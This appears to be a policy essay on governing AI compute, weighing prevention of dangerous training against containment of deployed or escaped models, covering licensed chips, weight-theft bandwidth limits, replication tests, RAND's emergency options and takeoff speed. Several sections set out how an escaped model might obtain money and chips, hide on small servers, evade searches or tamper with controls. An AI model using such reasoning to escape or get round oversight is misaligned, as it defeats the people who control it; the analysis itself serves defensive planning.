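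Fixed weights also have a safety drawback. If people discovered a dangerous flaw in an approved model, its developer could not retrain the copies built into chips. The developer could put filters around them, but if that wasn't enough, the owners would have to switch off or replace the chips. Governments would therefore need to be more confident in a model before approving it, and would still need to have inference controls available afterwards.

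### Chips that run only approved models

Holliday says that inference-only chips could be set up to run only models that have passed safety standards. Such chips would prevent new training and would not run stolen or secretly trained models, so they would be useful for containment as well as prevention.

The restriction does not have to be permanent. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip containing many small circuits that each check for a valid licence. A circuit generates a random number, the licensing authority signs it with a secret key, and the circuit checks the signature against a public key built into the chip. Old licences cannot be reused because each check uses a new random number. One calculation in the paper assumes a thousand circuits per chip, each needing two licences a day. On that schedule, chips would stop working within about half a day after the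 authority stopped issuing licences, whether because of an illegal training run or a dangerous model.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes a more flexible design, in which a tamper-resistant processor enforces rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, that several governments have agreed on and can update together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Fitting it to those chips would help because they must be monitored in the early years of a hardwired pause.

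Some of the simpler tools for stopping training would also protect the weights of finished models. If data could leave each rack at only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 116 days to send out a one-terabyte model through one rack, but only a little over a day through a hundred racks. If inspectors also recomputed outputs and left only 1% of the traffic unexplained, the theft through a hundred racks would again take about 116 days.

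| Tool | Use in preventing training | Use in containing a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Finds clusters large enough for a run | Finds machines that could host the model |
| Limits on communication | Stop chips from exchanging gradients efficiently | Slow the theft of weights |
| Recomputing outputs | Exposes undeclared training | Exposes undeclared models |
| Accounting for capacity | Leaves little spare compute for training | Leaves little spare compute for a hidden model |
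| Licensed chips | Authority can withhold licences from a large run | Authority can shut chips down |
| Chips with one approved model built in | Cannot change the weights | Cannot load another model |

None of this shows that an approved model is safe or that people are using it safely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes running automatic classifiers over all the prompts and outputs of any model capable of forbidden AI research. That goes well beyond checking what kind of work a chip is doing, and it raises the privacy problem Ansari describes. The classifiers would also have to cover nearly every relevant cluster, because inference needs so few chips.

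A complete shutdown can also be the wrong response. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises kill switches for disrupting everything else on the same system, and argues for chips that normally run at full speed and slow down when necessary. It also faults earlier proposals for guarding against people who should not have the chips while neglecting the model running on them, which might try to interfere with the controls. A mechanism meant both to prevent dangerous training and to contain deployed models would have to resist tampering by the model as well as by the chip's owner.

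The political problems may be harder to solve than the engineering ones. Whoever holds the licensing keys can switch off a country's AI services, and few governments would give a rival that power. Joint control reduces the risk of abuse, but if every party had to approve each licence, any one of them could cause a shutdown by refusing. Requiring every party to approve a shutdown instead would make it slow in an emergency.

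*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats the abilities to restrict training, inference and post-training as separate. Licensed chips are attractive partly because a government could pay for them before knowing which of these abilities it will need. Bandwidth limits alone are narrower, since they would still let a dangerous model exchange text with the outside world.

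## Whether an escaped model could be denied hardware

The developer of an escaped model cannot switch it off, so a government would have to act on the machines the model uses. The government could try to stop every copy, keep the number of surviving copies small, or keep the model away from the large clusters it would need to train a more capable successor. Control over chips would help most with denying the model large clusters and least with stopping every copy.

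Whether an escape looks recoverable also depends on the government's aim. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all. For the second kind, he calls for immediate investment in resilience to give an AI fewer ways to attack. A government that counts only the removal of every copy as regaining control may have to put most escapes by a capable model in that second group. Its prospects are better if it will accept a few scattered copies that cannot train a successor.

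### Money, chips and concealment

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do unaided, published an early analysis called *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, cites it in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) for the scenario in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies over the internet. Barnett also relies on METR for his account of autonomous replication. Such an AI would need money or another way to get access to chips, enough chips to run on, and a way to go unnoticed while it used them.

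Cost would do little to stop an escaped model from running a single copy of itself, but it would limit a large cluster more. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, each chip costs roughly $31,000. Eight of them can hold Kimi K2.6 and, with their price spread over four years, cost about $170 a day before electricity and the owner's profit. A small online business could pay for that. At the same rate, a thousand eight-chip servers would cost some $62 million a year, and 100,000 chips would cost about $190 million for a 90-day training run. Money matters much less if the model breaks into other people's computers instead of paying, though Vermeer thinks it might then have to scrounge for computing power on scattered machines and fight their defences.

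Small clusters are also much easier to conceal than large ones. But a hijacked machine has an owner who pays for it and may notice that it has slowed down.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how well models do on parts of this problem. Its RepliBench tests cover obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on new machines and keeping it running there. Some tests involve passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

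AISI considered these models unlikely to succeed under real conditions. The tests are simplified, and a real escape would take several steps without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The true figure could be lower, since the models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and stay in place. It could be higher, since a model can try again, though each failure gives someone a chance to notice. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to do so spontaneously.

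These results pose one problem for the backstop view. Customer checks by cloud companies are among the easiest controls to build on, but obtaining computing power is one of the tasks models do best in the tests.

The results are also more than a year old. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. Hacking skill would help a model spread to other people's machines, so models would probably score higher on replication today. The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that such skills can work outside controlled tests.

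### What control over chips could achieve

To show how hard it would be to stop every copy, the table gives investigators' chance of finding them all if each copy runs on a separate server and has the same independent chance of being found.

| Number of copies | 95% chance of finding each | 99% chance | 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% | 37% |

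If investigators had a 99% chance of finding each copy of an escaped model, independently of the others, they would still probably miss at least one copy out of a hundred. Real searches would not be independent. Some shared feature might expose many copies together, while investigators might miss every copy in a country that refused to cooperate.

A copy's weights can also sit on an ordinary drive, using no AI chips, until someone loads them again. A chip registry cannot reveal a stored file, so a government could never be sure it had found every copy and would have to keep watching the hardware indefinitely. Barnett's problem of verifying deletion is even harder here, because nobody knows who might hold a copy.

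Keeping the number of copies small is more realistic, because authorities don't have to find the last server. With 1% of the world's AI compute, an escaped model would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 25,000 eight-chip servers, each working on many tasks at once. A hundredth of that would be 250 servers. Governments and cloud companies could bring the number down towards 250 by removing the model from the large data centres, where most of the chips are. They would have to keep removing copies, since the remaining ones could multiply during the response.

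How much it helps to limit an escaped model's hardware depends on the danger. A model confined to 250 servers would be slower at running a huge hacking campaign or automating AI research, but it could still help someone design a pathogen. A government that mainly feared a pathogen would have little reason to feel reassured after removing most of the copies.

Control over chips is best suited to denying an escaped model a large cluster, because sites big enough for frontier training are hard to hide and few companies own them. A customer trying to rent one would attract a lot of attention from the supplier, and an intruder who took one over would displace paying customers. The model might stay hidden on a single server for months and still find it very hard to get access to a site that large.

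An escaped model could still improve itself on a smaller scale. Fine-tuning a model that took 10^26 FLOP to pre-train would typically need less than 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that in about eleven days and might go unnoticed. A human accomplice would be a more serious problem. If a government or company wanted a more capable model badly enough to provide the hardware, the authorities would face an illegal training project run by people, which limits on training are designed to stop.

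The monitoring used to enforce a training limit would also make it hard for an escaped model to train a successor. A government that had put prevention first would already have most of what it needed for this part of containment, but it would be much less prepared to find copies of the model on small servers.

### RAND's three emergency options

Vermeer asks what the United States could do if an AI had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He assumes the AI can affect physical systems and keep running without human maintenance. He considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, so he leaves out more local ones, such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

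The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads in space, inducing high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and the buildings that house large data centres may shield their chips well.

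Each detonation's field would also exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. At the same rate, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500. The military would have to space out the detonations to let the atmosphere recover.

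A nuclear electromagnetic pulse could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. It would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Nobody can find out how well a pulse would work without setting one off. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that if authorities knew where the AI was running, they would probably do better to cut the power there.

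The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it. The companies that run the internet's backbone could stop announcing routes through their networks, which would make most of the internet unreachable. Operators could shut down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Or people could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the places where submarine cables come ashore.

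The United States would struggle to do any of these alone. Most of the backbone companies are probably based elsewhere. Vermeer thinks targeting the root servers might be more tractable, because nine of the 12 organisations that operate them are based in the United States. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even then, many domain names would keep working for about a day, because other servers store their records. Physical disconnection would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

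Banks, utilities, emergency services and armed forces depend on the internet, so a long shutdown would do great harm. Vermeer thinks the routing and domain-name measures may be feasible, at least temporarily, but would work only if the AI could not communicate without those systems. He thinks physical disconnection is probably infeasible with today's infrastructure. None of the three would remove the AI from a machine it was already running on, and people would have to track it down without using the internet. At best, a shutdown would help keep the number of copies small and make it harder to train one model across many sites.

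The last option is to send other AI tools after the escaped model. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and remove it from infected machines. In principle, either could reach every machine the rogue AI had reached, and they would do less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown.

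People could also lose control of AI tools built to fight a rogue AI. Digital vermin, meaning programs that spread fast enough to compete with the rogue AI, would also use up the computing power of whoever owned the machines. Their designers could build in an off-switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. An AI built to hunt the rogue AI might need as much independence as its target to win, which is hard to combine with human control. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

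The defenders' main advantage is hardware. They could give entire data centres to a model hunting the escaped one, which might have to scavenge for computing power. If the escaped model had 1% of the world's AI compute and governments committed 10% to the hunt, the hunter would have ten times as much. Keeping the escaped model's share small would therefore help the defenders even if they couldn't find every copy.

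Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread around the world, which makes prevention more important. This gives the training-first view only limited support, because he examined what one country could do quickly and alone against an AI that had already spread worldwide. He did not evaluate local measures, or coordinated action against an AI that had reached only some of the world's data centres.

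### Working out who is attacking

All of these measures depend on the government knowing that it is dealing with an escaped model. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of a RAND exercise that tested what officials might do without that knowledge. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants, about a third of them current or former government officials, played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

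The participants wanted very different responses depending on the culprit. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government could not easily mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so one that wrongly blamed China could spend the first week antagonising the country whose help it most needed.

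They also identified steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. In every session they wanted to shut down only particular systems. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could coordinate the shutdown with the companies that owned them. They also worried that the AI might have compromised the communications they would use to organise a response.

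Many participants in the exercise thought that current capabilities would be inadequate and that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so widely. This is weak evidence about whether containment would work, because the designers wrote the AI's spread into the scenario and each session lasted only two hours. The exercise is better evidence about how a crisis might unfold. Even people with government experience could not settle on a response until they knew who the attacker was, and identifying the attacker could take longer than they had.

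### Preparing before an escape

Advocates of the backstop view can reply that governments would not need such extreme measures if they prepared beforehand. Vermeer partly agrees. He writes that if countries and companies had already coordinated, they could respond quickly at the local, regional and national levels, without relying on one worldwide action by the United States.

Other RAND researchers, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommend in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that governments track compute and that developers practise their procedures for escalating an incident. They note that there is no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

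With a chip registry, investigators could start from a list of sites and owners. If cloud companies had agreed on shutdown procedures, they could suspend suspicious accounts and isolate a single cluster while the rest of the data centre kept running. Mistakes would also do much less damage than with Vermeer's options, since a cloud company that isolated the wrong cluster could reconnect it.

This kind of preparation would almost certainly cost less than any of Vermeer's options, though neither he nor Somani and colleagues estimate its cost. A direct line to China would also be cheap. Participants in every session of RAND's exercise wanted one to use against a rogue AI. The United States has begun to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents, which could serve this purpose.

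Preparation works best at large, registered sites. It would achieve much less at small, unregistered clusters or in countries that refused to take part. These gaps matter a great deal to a government that wants to stop every copy, but less to one that is trying to keep the model out of large clusters.

Chips that run only while licensed could eventually close some of the gaps, because authorities could stop the running copies of a model by withholding licences, without knowing where the copies were. Licensing would have the worldwide reach that Vermeer looked for in a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, and the chips would work again once the licences resumed. But a general shutdown would also stop everyone else's AI, and it would leave stored copies of the model intact. Most chips in use today also lack the necessary circuits, so licensing could not help with an escape in the next few years.

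Legal powers would be easier to add. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act mainly target companies that develop or offer a model, but an escaped model might be running at a cloud company that did not know it was there. Neither bill seems to let an official order that company to isolate the cluster suspected of running the model. Congress could add that power, with compensation for owners when the suspicion proved wrong, without first agreeing on which training runs are dangerous.

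## How the speed of takeoff changes the priority

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capabilities rise once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. For compute governance, the useful measure is the time between the first clear warning of danger and the arrival of a model that nobody can stop. That time is years in a slow takeoff and weeks or a few months in a fast one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

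People usually infer that a fast takeoff favours prevention. Containment begins only after a dangerous model exists, so it fails if the danger grows faster than a government can respond. A training limit already in force doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time.

Suppose a model's capability doubles every T days and a response takes R days. By the time the response takes effect, capability has grown by a factor of:

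2^(R/T)

The table uses three response times. The United States took about three days to get Claude Fable 5 offline after its release. Thirty days is a guess at how long a harder case might take, with several companies involved and some copies of the model missing. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to move their chips into monitored facilities.

| Capability doubles every | Growth in 3 days | Growth in 30 days | Growth in 120 days |
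|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.02× | 1.2× | 2× |
| 10 days | 1.2× | 8× | 4,096× |
| 3 days | 2× | 1,024× | Over a trillion |

If a model's capability doubles every 120 days, a government that takes a month to respond faces much the same model it was warned about. If capability doubles every ten days, the model is eight times as capable by the time the government responds, and if it doubles every three days, officials can learn almost nothing about the current model from the original warning.

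The last column is a problem for the training-first view. A treaty takes much longer to put in place than a shutdown order, so a fast takeoff favours prevention only if the limits are already in force when the warning comes. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to sign once they understand the danger. If leaders need a clear warning to understand it, a fast takeoff leaves no time for the treaty either.

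Today's rates are close to those in the top row. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues on the blog Noahpinion, puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. At those rates, capabilities would grow 10% in software development and 15% in cybersecurity during a 30-day response.

### What the simple model omits

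Capability consists of many different abilities, and how hard a model is to switch off depends on whether it gains particular ones, such as installing itself on servers that nobody monitors. A model that can do tasks eight times as long therefore isn't eight times as hard to switch off. A 1.2-fold increase in task length might be enough for a model to gain such an ability if it was already close, but a model that was far away might not gain it even after an eightfold increase.

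The formula also keeps the doubling time constant, while a takeoff driven by AI research would probably speed up. Suppose the first doubling takes 120 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The first eight doublings would take about 500 days and the ninth only 20. A 30-day response would allow growth by a factor of about 1.2 at the start and about three after 500 days. Officials who had judged their response time adequate during the first year would by then find it too slow.

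A government could limit growth during the response by stopping the developer, on the first day, from using the model for research. It could then spend the rest of the month deciding what else to do. But the 30 days start only when someone recognises the warning, so any delay in detecting the problem adds to the total response time.

### Acceleration on existing chips

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), a paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. AI systems could improve only software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods. They could also design better chips, or automate the chip factories as well.

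Governments would have a reasonable chance of noticing the last two, because new chips have to come through the concentrated supply chain and factories take time to build. But a company could improve its algorithms a great deal using chips it bought years earlier, in a data centre that inspectors had already registered.

Barnett's worry about a research model that drives progress by inference alone concerns this kind of acceleration. A ceiling on training compute would still apply, but it would constrain capabilities less and less. At Ansari's rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so a tenfold safety margin lasts about two years. If AI systems doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year and the margin would last about one year. At ten times the pace, it would last eleven weeks.

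The draft treaty's restrictions on research are supposed to prevent this, but they rely on tracking a few hundred key people. Barnett notes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research.

A training limit would still have some effect, because many discoveries are useful only after a developer trains a new model with them. If each new model requires a large training run, inspectors can delay that run. But a developer can apply other discoveries to a model it already has, through more efficient inference, better tools or modest post-training.

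To stop the acceleration itself, a regulator would need to control the inference that developers use for AI research. It could cap how many chips a company devotes to that inference, or ban the use of certain models for AI research. The AI Futures Project's stopgap rule, that companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, would be an extreme form of this control.

Such a control would at least apply to sites that are easy to find. The illustrative training cluster described earlier could run up to about 154,000 copies of its model. A tenth of those copies would outnumber the roughly 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues count at the leading AI companies by about three to one, though one copy may do much less than one person. A research effort of that size needs a large data centre, and few companies have one. The difficulty is establishing what the chips inside are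 working on.

### Whether the acceleration has begun

In May 2026 the evidence on whether AI progress was accelerating was unclear. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos might mark the start of an acceleration. He cautioned that it was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

By August, Claude models led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to the company's own index of research automation. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the index measures how much of the work the models lead, and a company can hand a lot of work to AI without progressing much faster. In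 September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

METR has since produced a higher estimate. On 5 November it said Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed about 15 employees.

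The estimate depends heavily on an index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was less certain overall, and its researchers would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

Much of the difference from earlier estimates comes from unreleased models. thezvi notes that the speed-up was given as 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. METR got to 1.9 by including unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October. A government that judged takeoff speed from products on sale would have underestimated it.

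METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that about 80% of it came from the use of AI, but considers that figure very uncertain. This supports the concern about software. A rule that only kept Anthropic's training compute from growing faster would not have prevented the acceleration. A ceiling low enough to forbid the three new models might have prevented it, since Anthropic still had to train them.

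There are good reasons to treat the doubling cautiously. METR points out that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a real danger in a race, but the redaction leaves governments relying on METR's word for one of the most important numbers in AI policy.

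A different method gives a similar answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that an increase like this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. In a simple economic model where output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives exactly twice the output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which may well be false, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

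Even if growth became twice as fast, takeoff could still be slow. If a doubling time of seven months fell to three and a half, a 30-day response would allow growth by a factor of about 1.2. Takeoff would be fast if gains compounded, with each improved model speeding up work on the next. METR's researchers thought this could happen. Anthropic's staff told them that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but described "signs of life".

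### Whether experiments would slow it down

AI research relies largely on experiments, which need chips. Researchers try an idea on a small model and, if it helps, test it on larger ones. A company that acquired 100,000 AI researchers overnight would have no more chips for experiments than it had the day before, so sceptics of a fast takeoff expect those researchers to spend much of their time waiting. The sceptics also expect good ideas to become harder to find, and a big pre-training run still takes months.

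The effect of such a bottleneck can be calculated. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If AI made 55% of the company's work 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the company would work twice as fast, which is about what METR found. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would work only 2.2 times as fast. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers. The calculation still shows how a huge gain for individuals could produce a modest one for the company.

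People who expect a fast takeoff reply that experiments, the slow part, could take less time too. AI systems could choose more informative experiments, catch mistakes before a run starts and write code that uses the chips better. More efficient training methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

METR's findings favour this side, though not strongly. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data over the next 12 months. But its researchers were not confident in this conclusion, and had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as new information came in. thezvi adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding also covers only one company over one year, and a bottleneck could appear later if AI systems generated ideas faster than anyone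 could test them.

Takeoff will be slower if compute for experiments is scarce, and a regulator could slow it further by limiting chips for those experiments. If compute is not scarce, takeoff will be faster and limits on chips will slow it less. Controlling chips is therefore most useful when the need is less urgent, unless the regulator also controls the research models themselves.

A limit on experiments would also have to be much stricter than the proposed limits on training. The draft treaty requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of that size about every three and a half minutes, or more than 400 a day. The treaty would have to rely on its separate restrictions on research to stop these experiments.

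### Amodei's waiting period

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build better ones still. Amodei calls the full version, in which people no longer take part, "dangerous and ill-advised". He would slow it down by making developers wait before they use a new frontier model to improve future ones.

Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that the legal rule would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and only when a new model was significantly more capable. Developers could still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei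 calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently.

How much this slows a developer depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose the next model would take L days to build with the old model's help, and the new model would make that work s times as fast. Without a waiting period, the job takes L/s days. With a wait of W days, the old model keeps working in the meantime and the new one then does the rest, so the job takes W + (L − W)/s days. As long as the wait is shorter than L, the delay is:

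W × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2× | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10× | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule delays research very little while new models are only slightly better at it, but by nearly the whole waiting period when they are much better. Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor is therefore quite apt. The rule also limits how often one model can help to build the next. A developer could go through about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, and about 26 with a 14-day wait. A 14-day wait is therefore a weak limit on a fast takeoff, although it gives people time to study each model before it starts work on its successor.

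The proposal belongs partly to each side of the debate. It is an inference control, because the waiting period begins after a frontier model has been trained and restricts what the developer may use that model for. But its main purpose is to slow the creation of the next model. A regulator who looked only at the size of training runs would never notice a violation, and a kill switch would be unnecessarily severe, because customers and safety researchers could safely go on using the model.

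Enforcement would therefore depend on someone inside the company. The same model might look for security holes, which the rule allows, and improve a training method, which it doesn't, and the chips would do the same kind of work in both cases. Some research is also hard to classify, since a better way to train a model to follow instructions could make it both safer and more capable. Amodei wants outside evaluators with employee-like access, who could at least read the logs. thezvi praises that commitment but finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

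A developer could also obey the rule and still accelerate. It could keep using the old model, which has no limit on its research, to discover new methods by inference alone. Or it could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none was significantly more capable. Closing the first loophole would require a limit on the total AI research a company's models do. An agency could close the second by adding up the improvements over several months.

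Critics from industry object to giving anyone this power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects large companies to write the rules to suit themselves, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article openly scornful of the plan. The first objection applies more to Amodei's proposed powers to block training than to a fixed waiting period, though officials would still decide when to extend the wait and which models it covered. The second seems weaker here, because a small company without a frontier model would not have to wait.

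The more serious objection is that rivals won't slow down. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei himself says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new model doubled the pace of research and a company built two a year, a 90-day wait would set it back about three months a year, or a quarter to half of that lead. He proposes tighter export controls on China alongside the speed limit, which might recover some of that time.

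Others doubt Anthropic's sincerity. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses critic Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company, including that it uses huge amounts of compute internally to speed up AI research. A 14-day wait does little to change that. But a company that stopped such research alone would fall behind its competitors, which is why Amodei wants a law.

### If takeoff is slow

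In a slow takeoff, governments can learn from incidents before they face a model that nobody can stop. The order against Claude Fable 5 showed that export law was badly suited to the job, and within six weeks of the model's release, members of Congress had introduced bills with powers written for the purpose. Fist and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. That deadline is prompt if the doubling time is 120 days, but if it is three days, the model could be twice as capable by the time the report arrives.

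Fist and colleagues also describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026. It would require reports on any internal model that showed, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. These reports would give officials good early warning, provided they had time to act on it. Congress had not passed the two bills on emergency shutdowns by September, so even the current pace of AI development may be too fast for lawmakers who wait for an incident.

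A slower takeoff would give engineers time to finish the tools for checking what chips are doing, and give owners time to replace old chips with ones that need a licence to run. This would help both prevention and containment. Time to prepare hospitals, power companies and banks for attacks would help containment more than prevention, because those defences work even when somebody has stolen the model.

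But a slow takeoff also gives chips and methods time to spread. Epoch AI found that the world's total AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at Ansari's rate the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If both rates hold and the untracked share of compute stays constant, untracked chips could support about 475 times as many training runs for that capability after three years as they can today, but only about 1.7 times as many after three months. In a fast takeoff, the leading company's methods would improve much faster than Ansari's rate, but other people could use them only if they leaked.

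Barnett thinks several of these trends are already under way. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and researchers keep publishing better ways to train one model across scattered sites. States that expected a ban might stockpile chips to keep some capacity outside it. If more countries became serious AI developers, an agreement between the United States and China would no longer be enough.

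Open models are particularly hard to contain because nobody can recall published weights, and more people hold them each year that developers keep publishing. If one of these models later proved dangerous, perhaps because someone found a better way to run it, the years of warning would have helped only if governments had used them to limit publication or build defences. A training limit would last longer, at least until developers could train such a model on clusters too small to monitor.

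Restraint could also become harder politically. As businesses, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI, stopping its development will look more expensive, and the companies that sell it will have more money to lobby with. Barnett expects the most visible drawbacks of restraint to grow in this way, even if the risks of continuing are larger. Investors who had paid for data centres because they expected better models would object even if people could keep using existing ones.

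A slow takeoff may not produce a clear warning. If models lead a quarter of a company's research one year and a third the next, there is no obvious time to act. Fist and colleagues propose that the government decide beforehand what level of automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing down would be worthwhile, but they argue that their approach would be impossible to carry out later without preparation now.

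## How the ability to detect misalignment changes the priority

Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. The choice between prevention and containment depends a good deal on when it can be detected. If regulators could predict it before training, they could forbid the few runs that would produce misaligned models and would have little reason to limit every large run. If it becomes detectable only when a model is in wide use, governments need a way to stop models that are already running.

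### Before training, after training and in operation

The most useful kind of detection would be a reliable forecast, before training, of whether a run will produce a misaligned model. Governments could then stop those runs and allow the rest, and they would need containment mainly to prevent theft and misuse.

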